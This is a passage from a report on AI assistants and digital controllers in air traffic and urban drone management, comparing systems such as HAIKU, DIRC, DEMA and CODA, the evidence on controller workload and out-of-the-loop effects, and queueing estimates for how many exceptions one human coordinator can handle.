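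The two descriptions call for different tests. A coordinator with an assistant still makes the decisions, so researchers should measure whether those decisions become faster or better. A coordinator who oversees an executive system may have had nothing to do for an hour before the system raises an alert, so researchers should measure how quickly the coordinator grasps the situation. A good result on one test would be weak evidence of a good result on the other.

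By February 2024 the team had developed AI components and a first screen mock-up for the urban assistant, and had run a first round of validation for all six assistants. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* also lists a public report on a second round. Neither CORDIS page gives the number of participants, a handover rule or a result for the urban assistant, so the pages show that HAIKU evaluated it but not that it worked.

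The project's assistant for airport towers calculates the order in which aircraft should use a single runway, displays each aircraft's place on its electronic strip, and explains changes on request. The controller still gives every clearance. Kirwan and colleagues reviewed the design by using a list of 160 questions and then working through possible failures step by step.

Some participants in the first validation missed the arrows that marked a change in the order. More seriously, the failure analysis showed that if the connection between the program and the screen breaks, the old order stays on display and looks current. The reviewers also asked what happens if the order changes just as one controller replaces another at the desk. An urban assistant would have to solve both problems, because a coordinator who starts a shift in the middle of a closure has to learn immediately which drones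 the software is already moving.

### A digital controller for air taxis

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposes that software acting as a "digital controller" handle air taxis flying under visual flight rules in Hamburg Airport's control zone, while the tower controller continues to handle airliners. In earlier simulations, air taxis had added to controllers' workload, and many participants wanted a second controller for them, but air navigation providers hardly have the staff for that.

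Tyburzy, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of Operations for a Digital IAM Controller*, divide the work as follows:

| Task | What the software may do | What the human controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Clear air taxis to enter or leave the control zone, take off and land | Nothing in routine cases |
| Monitoring | Check each air taxi's separation from all other aircraft and whether it follows its clearance | Takes over if the software cannot resolve a deviation |
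| Flow | Negotiate arrival and departure times with the air taxi control centre, taking controllers' workload into account | A separate flow management position plans the traffic as a whole |
| Route changes | Approve a change that does not affect conventional traffic, and highlight it on the screen | Takes over the air taxi, with a stated reason, if conventional traffic might be affected |
| Attention guidance | Highlight the most relevant information | Decides what to do about it |
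| Emergencies | Collect and sort information, and offer advice | Handles the emergency |

Software that is barred from handling emergencies must still recognise them, and a pilot may report a warm battery without declaring an emergency. *Introducing digital air-traffic controllers for urban-air mobility* (Schier-Morgenthal, Abdellaoui and Metz, 2025) describes an earlier and more technical design and lists the radio messages that its software must understand. The list covers requests to enter the zone, landing reports, requests for a new route and mistakes in pilots' readbacks, but not distress calls.

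The earlier design also shows how a routine clearance would work. Before taking off from an inner-city landing site, an air taxi pilot asks by radio to enter the control zone. The software converts the speech into a command, counts the traffic in the zone and checks that no aircraft is above the site. If both checks succeed, it approves the request by voice, updates the flight's electronic strip and informs the urban traffic system. Otherwise, it tells the pilot to wait on the ground. These steps form a decision tree of fixed rules, supported by algorithms that calculate time slots and flight paths. Speech recognition is the part most likely to need machine learning.

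Schier-Morgenthal and colleagues tested this design without controllers, working through the software's steps on paper for 15 air taxi flights from a recorded simulation. The flights required 45 actions, such as clearances, holds and changes of route. Four air taxis had to wait because they would have raised traffic above six aircraft in five minutes, a limit that came from controllers' comments.

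The software could order an air taxi to hold but had no rule for releasing it, so the researchers released aircraft first come, first served. With that addition, all 15 flights reached their destinations. The researchers acknowledge that a real system should also consider how much energy each aircraft has left. Suppose each landing blocks the approach for three minutes. Air taxi A has been holding longest and can fly for another 12 minutes, while B can fly for only five. Under first come, first served, A would land first and B would run out of energy a minute before its turn ended. Both would land safely if B went first.

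The walkthrough revealed two other gaps. The design relied on position, radio and flight plan data arriving in sync, which does not happen in practice. It also set no limit on how quickly the software could issue commands, so several could go out at once and confuse the people listening. Schier-Morgenthal and colleagues suggest slowing the output to human speed.

The handover to the human controller had not yet been worked out in detail, but in one example, software that does not understand a radio request asks the pilot to repeat it. If it still does not understand, it tells the pilot not to go beyond the point already cleared and passes the flight to the human controller, with a note about the unclear request. This gives the controller a stable situation and some time to deal with the request.

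The two versions differ on what happens when an air taxi wants to cross the airliners' final approach. In the earlier design, the software sends the new route to the human controller, who can accept or refuse it. Tyburzy and colleagues would instead have the software hand control of the whole flight to the controller. The controller would then have to talk to the pilot and watch the flight until it has left the approach area, rather than make a single decision about the route, but it would be more obvious who is in charge during the crossing.

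Controllers have discussed the concept in a workshop, and DLR planned simulations with them for summer 2026. The software's task is easier at Hamburg than it might be elsewhere because the air taxi routes hardly meet airliner traffic except where they cross the final approach. An airport with more crossings would need different rules, and tower controllers would have to make more of the decisions.

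### DIRC and the claim of 25% more traffic

DLR has gone further with DIRC, a digital controller for airliners at cruising altitude. It developed DIRC in LOKI, a four-year project on cooperation between aviation staff and AI. Two controllers normally manage an en route sector, but DIRC is meant to let one controller manage it with software as a partner.

According to *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025), DIRC can guide a flight through the sector, change its altitude, pass it to the next sector, and detect and resolve conflicts, all without approval for each action. It calls the human controller when it calculates that one of its flights is entering a congested area or is likely to develop a conflict that it cannot handle safely.

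DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic in simulations than the sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* gives the result as up to 125% of declared capacity and says the traffic was handled "safely and efficiently" in exercises with European controllers. The figure may come from a validation study that Bruder (2024), LOKI's scientific lead, had scheduled for autumn 2025.

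In a sector with a declared capacity of 60 flights an hour, 125% would be 75 flights. How impressive this is depends on the number of people at the desk:

| Who manages the sector | Flights an hour | Flights per person |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers at the declared maximum | 60 | 30 |
| Two controllers with DIRC at 125% | 75 | 37.5 |
| One controller with DIRC at 125% | 75 | 75 |

DLR presents DIRC as a tool for single-controller operations, which suggests that the last row applies, but neither announcement says how the 125% runs were staffed, how many controllers took part, how long traffic stayed at that level, or what DLR counted as safe. Declared capacity is a planning limit, so a team without DIRC might also exceed it for a while. A convincing test would have the same controllers handle the same traffic with and without DIRC, then compare losses of separation, workload and delays.

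The 125% figure often appears alongside an older one of 80%. Engel and colleagues write that a single controller handled up to 80% of a sector's maximum with DIRC's support. But Böhm, Meier and colleagues, in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, attribute the 80% to an earlier set of assistance tools. There were so many of these tools that they created extra work, so DLR then developed a digital controller that gives commands itself. The rise from 80% to 125% therefore does not show improvement in a single system.

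The claimed savings are even less certain. Engel and colleagues estimate that DIRC could save European air navigation providers up to €560 million a year. They assume it would do 35% of controllers' work and apply that share to the €1.6 billion cost of en route controllers. They based the 35% on the 80% trial, so the confusion over which system DLR tested also affects this estimate.

### What the person at the screen notices

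Böhm and colleagues tested how a human controller should communicate with the digital one. They began with three designs: an adapted flight strip display, a separate screen and a voice interface. Ten experts discussed the designs in a workshop, and the researchers dropped the voice interface because its sounds disturbed concentration.

On the flight strip display, green marks aircraft that the digital controller is handling, and orange marks those affected by a problem. A text box describes the planned action, with buttons to accept or decline it. A separate screen repeats part of the radar picture and adds a short explanation of the problem, the proposed solution and several possible responses.

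Four controllers and six air traffic experts then tried both designs in three situations: a conflict, an emergency and a request for a more direct route. Each participant looked at a still image of the traffic, heard a tone, dealt with the digital controller's request and turned back to the main display. The participant then had to find what had changed in the image.

| Measure | Flight strips | Separate screen |
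|---|---|---|
| Average rating, out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Time to deal with the request | 19.6 s | 18.9 s |
| Glances between displays | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Participants who found the change | 67% | 63% |
| Time taken to find it | 13.7 s | 13.6 s |

Participants preferred the separate screen and looked back and forth less with it, but they were no better at noticing what had changed. They missed about a third of the changes with either design. They noticed changes much more often in the conflict than in the other two situations, which Böhm and colleagues attributed to the kind of change they had made to each image. In the emergency, only 44% of participants using flight strips noticed the change.

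A test of ten people looking at still images is too limited to show how often working controllers would miss something. The more robust finding is that even a short, well-designed request takes about 19 seconds of someone's attention, during which a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 285 metres. An assistant should therefore explain each request and, afterwards, tell the person what changed elsewhere.

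The prototype divided traffic by height. The digital controller guided everything above flight level 365, or about 36,500 feet, and called the human controller if it could not solve a problem or had to guide an aircraft below that level. Participants liked the clear division but found it complicated in emergencies, when they needed to act quickly. They did not expect the software to cope with complex situations and preferred to guide those aircraft themselves.

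### Why controllers rejected one of DEMA's tasks

*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes DEMA, a Swedish assistant that gives en route controllers more choice over what to delegate. The team comes from the university and the air navigation provider behind HAIKU's urban assistant and used the same UTM City simulator, but the traffic in its scenarios consisted of conventional aircraft.

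Five air traffic control experts took part in a workshop, one of them online and one only for the design session. Two participants had 25 and 35 years of experience. Another had trained as a controller but never worked as one. Two controllers tried the first two versions of an AI assistant in simulation, and the group then designed a third.

| Version | What DEMA does | Controllers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
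| DEMA-1 | Coordinates a route close to the sector border with the neighbouring sector | Workable, but showed too much detail |
| DEMA-2 | Takes charge of one flight and resolves its conflicts with three others | Problematic |
| DEMA-3 | Watches for a more direct route around restricted areas and reports when one is available | Designed by the participants and played through in the simulator |

The controllers objected mainly that DEMA-2 took one aircraft out of a situation they were still managing. Any of the other three pilots could request a different route at any time, and the controllers did not know how DEMA would respond. It showed them the positions and the conflict, which they already knew about, but they wanted to know which factors it used and how well it could adapt. They also worried that they would lose their skills if DEMA handled the ordinary conflicts and passed them only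 the difficult ones.

DEMA-3 does a much smaller job. In the test scenario, an aircraft flying from Norway to Poland has to avoid a restricted area and can turn onto a shorter route only after it has flown far enough, which can take up to 30 minutes. Soon after take-off, the controller sets DEMA to monitor the flight. When the shorter route becomes clear of restricted areas, DEMA displays a message and opens the existing conflict-checking tool. The controller takes about ten seconds to check for other traffic, then decides whether to clear the turn.

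Participants trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this reflects participants' trust in the two existing tools that DEMA operates. They also suggest that it may reflect the consequences of errors, because a missed shortcut wastes fuel, while a missed conflict could cause a collision. The workshop was too small to show which explanation is right, and the researchers did not measure workload or safety.

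The first two versions of DEMA put a timer on every message and took a default action if the controller didn't respond in time. Whether that is safe depends on the default. If it keeps an aircraft on its current, conflict-free route, a missed message causes a short delay. But if it changes the route, a controller who was busy with another aircraft may have agreed to the change without reading it.

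### CODA and help that depends on workload

The first four systems hand over tasks according to the traffic. CODA, a European project for en route control, also takes the controller's condition into account. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe three modes:

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller can do |
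|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Does the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends an action | Confirms or rejects it before anything happens |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts an action and announces it | Vetoes it |

CODA changes mode in response to the amount of traffic, the number and difficulty of tasks, and estimates of whether the controller is ready for more work. The estimates may draw on brain activity, heartbeat, eye movements and skin conductance. CODA uses forecasts as well as current values, so it can offer help before a busy period begins. This automatic switching is called adaptive automation. Most of the evidence for its benefits comes from outside urban air traffic.

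The project restricts its assistant, CODA, to non-critical tasks. The controller always handles aircraft separation and conflict resolution, even in Proactive-Strong mode. The screen shows who owns each task, with a brief explanation of what CODA is doing. The controller can interrupt or reverse CODA's actions.

Veyrié and colleagues warn that the triggers for switching must be stable, because unexpected changes would undermine trust. In a hypothetical case, if CODA offered more help above 12 aircraft and withdrew it at 12 or fewer, tasks would keep moving back and forth as traffic fluctuated between 12 and 13. Using two thresholds prevents this. CODA could, for example, offer help above 14 aircraft and withdraw it only below 10. The same principle applies to readings from body sensors, which vary even when the workload does not.

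CODA's design drew on structured workshops with expert controllers, who discussed which tasks they would delegate, when CODA should switch modes and how much it should explain. These workshops help show what controllers might accept. Veyrié and colleagues do not claim that CODA increases capacity, and they leave measurements from simulations to a companion paper. They also do not regard CODA as an operational example of collaboration, EASA's category 2B.

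### When each system gives work back

| System | What returns work to a person | Strongest published test described here |
|---|---|---|
| HAIKU, urban traffic | In the executive version, any situation in which intervention is "necessary" | First validation round, with no results in the project summary |
| Digital controller for air taxis | An emergency, an effect on conventional traffic, or a problem it cannot solve | Paper walkthrough of 15 flights, plus a workshop |
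| DIRC | A flight becomes too complex for it | Simulations with controllers, reported without participant numbers |
| DEMA | It finishes the check it was given, or needs an answer | Simulation and workshop with five experts |
| CODA | The controller vetoes an action, or lower workload triggers a change of mode | Design workshops with expert controllers |

HAIKU's word "necessary" is too vague for a programmer to implement. The air taxi controller's conditions are more precise, although someone still has to define when a route "affects" an airliner. A fixed distance would work in most cases, but a slow air taxi crossing ahead of a fast airliner also needs a time margin.

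DIRC and CODA may have opposite effects on a controller's workload when traffic becomes difficult. DIRC adds work by returning flights that have become too complex, while CODA responds to a heavier workload by taking on more routine tasks. The two approaches could work together if the assistant took over coordination messages and record-keeping just before it returned a difficult flight. Otherwise, software that relieves a controller most of the time could add the most work when traffic is hardest to manage.

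When the person receives the task, the situation must also allow some delay. Before the air taxi controller passes an unclear request to a person, it tells the pilot not to go beyond the last cleared point. A drone could hover or circle while it waits for a human decision, if it has enough battery and the space around it is clear.

Handing a task back to the software also needs a rule. Suppose the tower controller takes over an air taxi to let it cross the final approach. Once it has crossed, the controller may assume that the software has resumed control, while the software still lists the flight as the controller's. The system should show one owner at all times and change it only after the receiving side confirms. If no confirmation arrives, the current owner keeps the flight and the system raises an alert.

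### What carries over to a city

The Hamburg case is the closest of these to urban traffic, but even there the air taxis have pilots who ask for clearances by radio and avoid each other by eye. Drone operators in U-space do not take instructions from a controller, so the air taxi design is more useful where air taxis or drones meet an airport's conventional traffic than for parcel deliveries across the rest of the city.

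DIRC's 25% figure describes extra traffic in a sector where people can already separate every aircraft themselves. It does not apply to several hundred drones, because nobody could separate that many, so there is no human maximum to raise by a quarter. An en route controller who takes back an airliner also returns to a familiar task, whereas a traffic coordinator who suddenly had to steer 40 drones by hand would be doing a job that had never been manual.

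The number of handovers is another limit. If a coordinator oversaw 200 flights an hour, the software returned 5% of them, and each took 19 seconds, as in the interface test, those ten flights would take about three minutes an hour. Although that average workload is low, a thunderstorm that made the software return 30 flights within five minutes would create nine and a half minutes of work just when the coordinator was most needed.

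When one problem affects many flights, an urban assistant should refer it to the coordinator once, rather than flight by flight. In a storm, for example, it could give the coordinator a choice between closing the airspace over the eastern half of the city and keeping one corridor open for medical drones. The software would continue to steer the aircraft under either decision. If the coordinator did not answer in time, the software would apply a safe default, such as stopping new take-offs.

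DEMA-3's way of working should transfer well. A coordinator could tell an assistant to watch a closed area above a concert and report when the last helicopter has left. This would save the coordinator an hour of checking the area, and if the assistant failed to report, the airspace would just stay closed longer. The coordinator would still have to check now and then that the assistant was running.

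With DEMA-2, controllers disliked giving software one aircraft in a group they were managing themselves. This objection matters in a city too, because one drone's detour can create conflicts for several others. Assigning all drones in an area to software avoids this mix, as do DIRC's division by height and Hamburg's separate treatment of air taxis. Difficulty remains when a rescue helicopter, a failing drone or an air taxi on a shortcut crosses between the traffic managed by software and the traffic managed by people. Future trials should concentrate on these crossings and include several at once, handled by a person who has had little to do beforehand.

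## Workload and the ability to intervene

If software takes over routine traffic, people should have more attention for difficult cases. Simulations suggest that air taxis add work for controllers and that simpler procedures can remove some of it. It is less clear that people with less to do will be ready to intervene when the software fails. Most of the evidence on this comes from conventional air traffic control, and much of it is discouraging.

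### How much work air taxis added at Hamburg

DLR researchers have published two different figures for how much air taxis increase controllers' workload at Hamburg Airport, both based on simulations that DLR ran between October and December 2022. In *Impact of airtaxi operations in the control zone on air traffic controllers*, Schier-Morgenthal and Metz (2024) report a 44% rise in workload and an 18% loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. They include the measurements behind these figures. A later paper on a digital controller by Schier-Morgenthal and colleagues cites the same simulations but gives a rise of about 30%, and does not explain the difference. The 44% figure is therefore better documented.

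Ten controllers took part, none of them from Hamburg. Each worked for an hour with 44 conventional aircraft, an hour with 15 air taxis added, and an hour with the added traffic and a display that highlighted the air taxis' active routes. Every five minutes the controllers rated their workload from 1 (underused) to 5 (excessive). After each run they answered six questions about their situation awareness, which gave a score from 0 to 6.

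The 44% rise in workload did not bring the controllers close to overload. In a companion experiment with the same ten people, Metz and Schier-Morgenthal (2024), in *Extending air traffic control tasks to control air taxis*, recorded an average workload of 2.55 for the same mix of airliners and air taxis. If the rating in the main experiment was similar, workload rose from about 1.8, slightly below "relaxed", to about halfway between "relaxed" and "comfortable". The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. If the same ratings were shifted to a scale from 0 to 4, the rise would be about 100%. The loss of situation awareness was roughly one point out of six.

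None of these differences was statistically significant. Tyburzy and colleagues call the extra workload unsustainable, while Schier-Morgenthal and Metz consider it acceptable. The disagreement is partly about the future, since Tyburzy and colleagues are considering growing traffic and a shortage of controllers, which the simulation did not test.

The airliners' delays may matter more than the ratings, because a controller can feel comfortable and still be late with the next instruction. With air taxis present, the runways handled 7% fewer airliners, departing aircraft took 19% longer to get from the gate into the air, and arriving aircraft took 12% longer to reach the gate. Schier-Morgenthal and Metz think the controllers were watching the air taxis when they should have been giving clearances at the runways.

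### What NASA found at higher traffic levels

*Exploring human factors issues for urban air mobility operations*, by Edwards, Verma and Keeler, describes a NASA simulation of Dallas with much heavier traffic. Six recently retired tower controllers worked at three positions, two at each. One position was at Dallas Fort Worth airport, one was at the smaller Addison airport, and one handled only air taxis around Dallas Love Field. Each 40-minute run added 115, 167 or 225 air taxis to ordinary traffic. The controllers could refuse to let an air taxi in, and they rated their workload every four minutes on a five-point scale like the one used at Hamburg.

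Edwards and colleagues also changed the procedures. Under current rules, a controller must radio each pilot an altitude, a speed and a transponder code. A letter of agreement between the air taxi companies and the control towers can set these in advance for each named route, so the controller only has to clear the pilot for the route. In a third arrangement, the researchers added routes that kept the air taxis away from airliners.

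| Procedure | Average workload, low / medium / high traffic | Air taxis accepted, low / medium / high traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter routes, full radio calls | 2.87 / 3.19 / 3.45 | 85% / 72% / 68% |
| Helicopter routes, short radio calls | 1.95 / 2.60 / 3.19 | 87% / 89% / 78% |
| New routes, short radio calls | 2.24 / 2.89 / 3.13 | about 96% at every level |

With full radio calls, the average workload rating stayed well below 4 even in the heaviest traffic, but the controllers kept it there by turning away almost a third of the air taxis. Edwards and colleagues therefore describe the medium and high traffic levels as unmanageable. Ratings also differed widely between positions, which the average doesn't show. In heavy traffic, the Dallas Fort Worth controllers rated their workload at 4.43 and those at Addison at 2.10, because few routes crossed Addison's airspace.

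Short radio calls let the Dallas Fort Worth controllers accept about 159 air taxis in the heaviest traffic instead of 105. Their workload hardly changed, falling from 4.43 to 4.05, because the extra flights took up most of the effort the short calls saved. A city that introduces an AI assistant to relieve its coordinators may see the same result, because operators will want to fly more once the coordinators appear to have time.

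New routes can also shift work from one controller position to another. At medium traffic, the workload of the Love Field controllers rose from 2.80 to 4.55 with the new routes, although these controllers also accepted more air taxis. There were only two people per position, so the increase could be due to chance, and Edwards and colleagues call their results provisional. Workload did not differ significantly between the procedures, but the number of air taxis accepted did at the highest traffic level.

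The short calls did not need AI, so standard routes and agreed codes are worth trying before a city buys an assistant to read out long clearances.

Another NASA simulation, this one of conventional traffic, offers some evidence that relief from routine work protects controllers' attention. *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (Claudatos, 2018) reanalysed data from eight retired controllers who worked with and without automated support for routine tasks. More traffic significantly worsened how well they detected conflicts only when they had no such support. However, the software was working, and the controllers were still looking for conflicts themselves.

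### Why less work can make intervention harder

Controllers who guide aircraft themselves know why each one is where it is because they directed it there, but someone who only watches software do the work has to reconstruct that knowledge before stepping in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it has several causes that can add up.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, tends to decline during a long watch. Over-reliance can affect even someone who is fully alert. If the software has been right in the last 5,000 cases, checking case 5,001 seems a waste of time. Skill loss takes months or years. People who no longer resolve conflicts forget how to do it, and a new traffic coordinator may never have learned.

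Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with a tool that warned them when two aircraft were in conflict. The simulated pilots chose their own routes, which makes the setting somewhat closer to drone traffic than most experiments with controllers. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and reported less workload. In a second experiment the tool was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it than with it. That comparison rests on a single conflict, so it does not show how often a tool would make controllers miss something. But the participants were professionals, and the tool only gave warnings, without taking over any of their decisions.

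Arathi Sethumadhavan found a similar effect when she trained 72 people on a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had worked with more of it were less able to detect collisions (General Aviation News, 2009). The participants had just learned the task, so the loss of long-practised skills cannot explain the result.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) to see whether such results form a pattern. They ranked the systems in each experiment by how much work the automation did. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to helping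 select the action.

In EASA's terms, that boundary lies roughly between category 1A, where AI helps a person perceive, and 1B, where it helps the person choose. A coordinator can therefore begin to fall out of the loop while still formally making every decision. Staying on the safer side of the boundary is no guarantee either, as Metzger and Parasuraman's tool illustrates.

Researchers disagree about how well these experiments predict what happens in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use them to predict performance in complex systems, which in their view differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. They would rather study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find. The National Academies had also cautioned that some effects of automation seen in cockpits and other fields might not appear in air traffic control.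 Even the workload of supervision is uncertain. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies of partly automated cars found the driver's workload unsuitable, while others found it much the same as in manual driving.

These objections weaken any precise forecast for a city, but they are no reason to expect that a coordinator will stay alert. Whoever relies on that alertness should bear the burden of proof.

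Controllers report some of the same problems. Cindy Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa, North America, Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate. Her 2026 summary for allAfrica lists complacency, over-reliance, fading manual skills and extra work whenever the automation failed. Respondents said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it. Most also worked around the limits of their systems, and some of these workarounds had led to aircraft coming closer together than they should.

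The summary gives no sample size or percentages, so it shows that these problems occur but not how common they are. Hendrikse also cites a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022. The rise is weak evidence against automation, because flying was recovering from the pandemic and many private aircraft accidents have nothing to do with a controller.

### How many exceptions one person can handle

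Supervision by exception assumes that a person is free when the software refers a flight. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 flights an hour, the software refers 2% of them to one coordinator, who spends an average of 90 seconds on each. Those 20 cases take 30 minutes, which leaves the coordinator free for half of each hour.

That sounds comfortable, but cases do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and the handling times vary randomly around the average (an exponential distribution, in mathematical terms). The average wait before the coordinator starts on a case is then

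W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where S is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the time that the coordinator is busy. At 1,000 flights an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 90 seconds.

| Flights an hour | Cases an hour | Coordinator busy | Average wait | Average wait plus handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 25% | 30 s | 2 min |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 90 s | 3 min |
| 1,600 | 32 | 80% | 360 s | 7.5 min |
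| 1,800 | 36 | 90% | 810 s | 15 min |
| 2,000 | 40 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When traffic rises 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600 flights, the wait becomes four times as long. The coordinator still has a fifth of the hour free, so a manager who looks only at how busy the coordinator is would miss the longer wait.

The formula treats cases as unrelated, so it can underestimate waits when one cause affects many drones. A jammer could affect 12 drones at once, and the last would wait 16 and a half minutes. The formula can also overestimate the average wait, which would be half as long if every case took exactly 90 seconds. The coordinator could take urgent cases first, which would shorten the wait for those and lengthen it for the rest.

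Better software shortens the wait for the coordinator less if it removes only the easy cases. Suppose that, at 1,600 flights an hour, an upgrade halves the share of flights referred to the coordinator, from 2% to 1%. If the remaining cases still take 90 seconds each, the wait falls from 360 seconds to 60. If they are the hard ones and take 150 seconds on average, it falls only to 300.

A second coordinator helps far more. When two people take cases from a shared queue, the average wait at 1,600 flights an hour drops from 360 seconds to 17, but both would have to know the whole city's traffic well enough to take any case. If each handled half the city's traffic and could not help the other, the average wait would be 60 seconds.

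The calculation also assumes that the coordinator works at full speed from the start. If someone who has lost track of the traffic needs another 30 seconds to understand each case, the handling time at 1,000 flights an hour rises to 120 seconds and the average wait increases by 150 seconds, to 240.

Very light traffic has the opposite problem. At 50 flights an hour, the coordinator gets about one case an hour and spends 2.5% of the time on it. By the formula, hardly anyone waits, but the formula does not account for boredom. A person who has not touched the traffic for an hour may take much longer than 90 seconds to handle a case. Giving the coordinator unrelated work can solve this only if that work is easy to drop.

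### Twenty seconds before a collision

Two drones that are 800 metres apart and closing at 40 m/s will meet in 20 seconds. At 1,000 flights an hour, about 45% of the cases in the example would wait longer than that before the coordinator looked at them.

Even a coordinator who was free would probably act too late. Takeover time is the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and act effectively. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coordinator takes four seconds to notice the alarm, eight to find the drones and see what is wrong, and five to choose a manoeuvre. The command then takes three seconds to reach the drone, and the drone takes another five to move far enough aside. In those 25 seconds, the drones get a kilometre closer to each other.

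Real reactions may well be slower. Pilots startled by a sudden event usually need about 20 seconds to think clearly again, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the HAIKU project. A coordinator on the ground is in no personal danger and may be startled less. But in DLR's interface test, participants needed about 19 seconds to deal with a prepared request they were waiting for.

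An earlier alarm would not solve the problem. To give a coordinator 90 seconds, the software would have to predict the conflict when the drones were 3.6 km apart. At that distance, the position and speed errors used earlier for the conflict test would produce a typical error of about 64 metres in the drones' predicted relative position, which is more than the 50-metre minimum distance. The coordinator would spend the extra time on predicted conflicts, most of which would never happen.

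A person therefore cannot serve as the backup for resolving an individual conflict between drones in dense traffic. The drones' own collision avoidance has to do that. Anyone who claims otherwise in a safety case should have to show it in a trial that measures the time until the aircraft are safely apart, not just how quickly the coordinator reacts with a first click.

People do better when a problem develops slowly. A drone with a weakening battery, a thunderstorm 15 minutes away or a landing site that is filling up leaves time to wait and think. The software should refer these cases to the coordinator while several options are still open.

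### Adaptive task sharing and manual work

*What to Automate* (2013) attributes many failures of automation to designers who set a fixed level of automation. It proposes letting the division of work change with the situation, as it does with the CODA assistant. The person then gets help in heavy traffic and has something to do in light traffic.

An adaptive assistant also does the most work when traffic is heaviest. Suppose it handles half of the 32 cases an hour in the example, and then stops working. The coordinator's load doubles within minutes, and half of the new cases are of a kind that the software had been handling. Edwards and colleagues call for more research on such sudden changes in demand, because workload depends partly on what a controller was doing beforehand. No trial described here has tested what happens when an adaptive assistant fails at the busiest moment in urban traffic.

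Regular manual work is meant to maintain skills, and experiments in simulated air traffic control give some support for this. Participants who were better at judging manually whether two aircraft were in conflict also intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed. But manual skill explained only part of the difference between participants, and the result does not prove that practice would help, since the skilled participants may have been more attentive.

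An en route controller works manually by guiding aircraft without the assistant for an hour. Nobody can guide a thousand drones that way, so a coordinator would need a smaller task. The coordinator could run a single district with five or six drones in the air while on-board collision avoidance stays active, and would learn how the drones respond to commands and how long they take to clear an area. This should happen in quiet traffic, while another person watches the rest of the city.

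### Explanations and better displays

Giving controllers more information does not always help them, even when they like having it. In the Hamburg simulations, most of the controllers said they worked better with the display that highlighted air taxi routes. But with it, their rated situation awareness was another 9% lower, their workload was unchanged, and departing aircraft took a further 18% longer to get into the air. Air taxi flights became 2% shorter, and arriving airliners reached the gate 6% sooner. The controllers may have needed more practice with the display, and the differences could be due to chance. In the companion experiment, situation awareness was slightly better and workload slightly lower with a version that also showed flocks of birds, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

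An explanation has to be short enough to use in the time available. With 20 seconds left to keep two drones apart, a coordinator cannot read why the software prefers a left turn. HAIKU's prototype for a startled pilot points to the instruments that matter and leaves out the reasons. An urban assistant could similarly mark the two drones and the free space beside them. The longer explanation is useful afterwards, or for slow decisions such as whether to keep a corridor closed.

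Explanations also do little for someone who has no reason to look, but a warning from a separate program can give them a reason. In an experiment with 192 participants on a simulated air traffic task, one program resolved conflicts and another only highlighted them. When the resolving program failed, fewer people with the highlighting missed the failure, and they noticed it sooner than those without it, by 23.6 seconds. That is longer than the time to collision in the example of the two drones. The highlighting helps only if it still works when the other program fails, which is a reason to build the two programs separately and give them different data.

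### Simulator practice

Real failures may be too rare for coordinators to learn from. Suppose that once in 500,000 flights, the software makes a dangerous error that only a person could catch. A coordinator who oversees 1,000 flights an hour, six hours a shift and 200 shifts a year would see 1.2 million flights and two or three such errors a year. One simulator session a month with five failures in each would add 60 simulated failures a year.

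The Hamburg experiments suggest that people learn routine traffic quickly. After several more runs, the controllers' air taxi flights were a statistically significant 6% shorter, even though the controllers now also had to warn pilots about birds. Metz and Schier-Morgenthal suspect a training effect, but they point out that the controllers may also have been more alert because they expected trouble. A coordinator on an ordinary night shift doesn't expect trouble and so may be less alert.

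Some simulator sessions should have no failure, and others should have one after an hour of dull traffic. Some failures should raise no alarm, such as a screen that has stopped updating. Hendrikse's survey found that existing training did not fully prepare controllers to work with automated systems in practice. A city could check its own training by measuring how long coordinators take to notice a frozen screen at the start and end of the course, and again six months later.

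### Limiting traffic to what people can recover

Limiting traffic is the only remedy that doesn't depend on anyone paying better attention. Controllers already do it, as the refusals in Dallas show. Schier-Morgenthal and Metz propose doing it systematically, by giving each air taxi a time to enter the control zone, calculated from a model of the controller's workload. They note that a controller at Hamburg has to give immediate instructions while planning more than 15 minutes ahead, the length of an air taxi flight. An automatic limit would take over that planning.

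In the example, if the city wants an average wait of no more than 30 seconds, the queue formula shows that one coordinator can be busy only a quarter of the time, which allows 500 flights an hour. Two coordinators sharing a queue could handle 2,000 flights an hour with the same average wait. A city that wants more traffic would do better to have coordinators share a queue than to give one of them more work. It should also lower the limit when the second coordinator takes a break.

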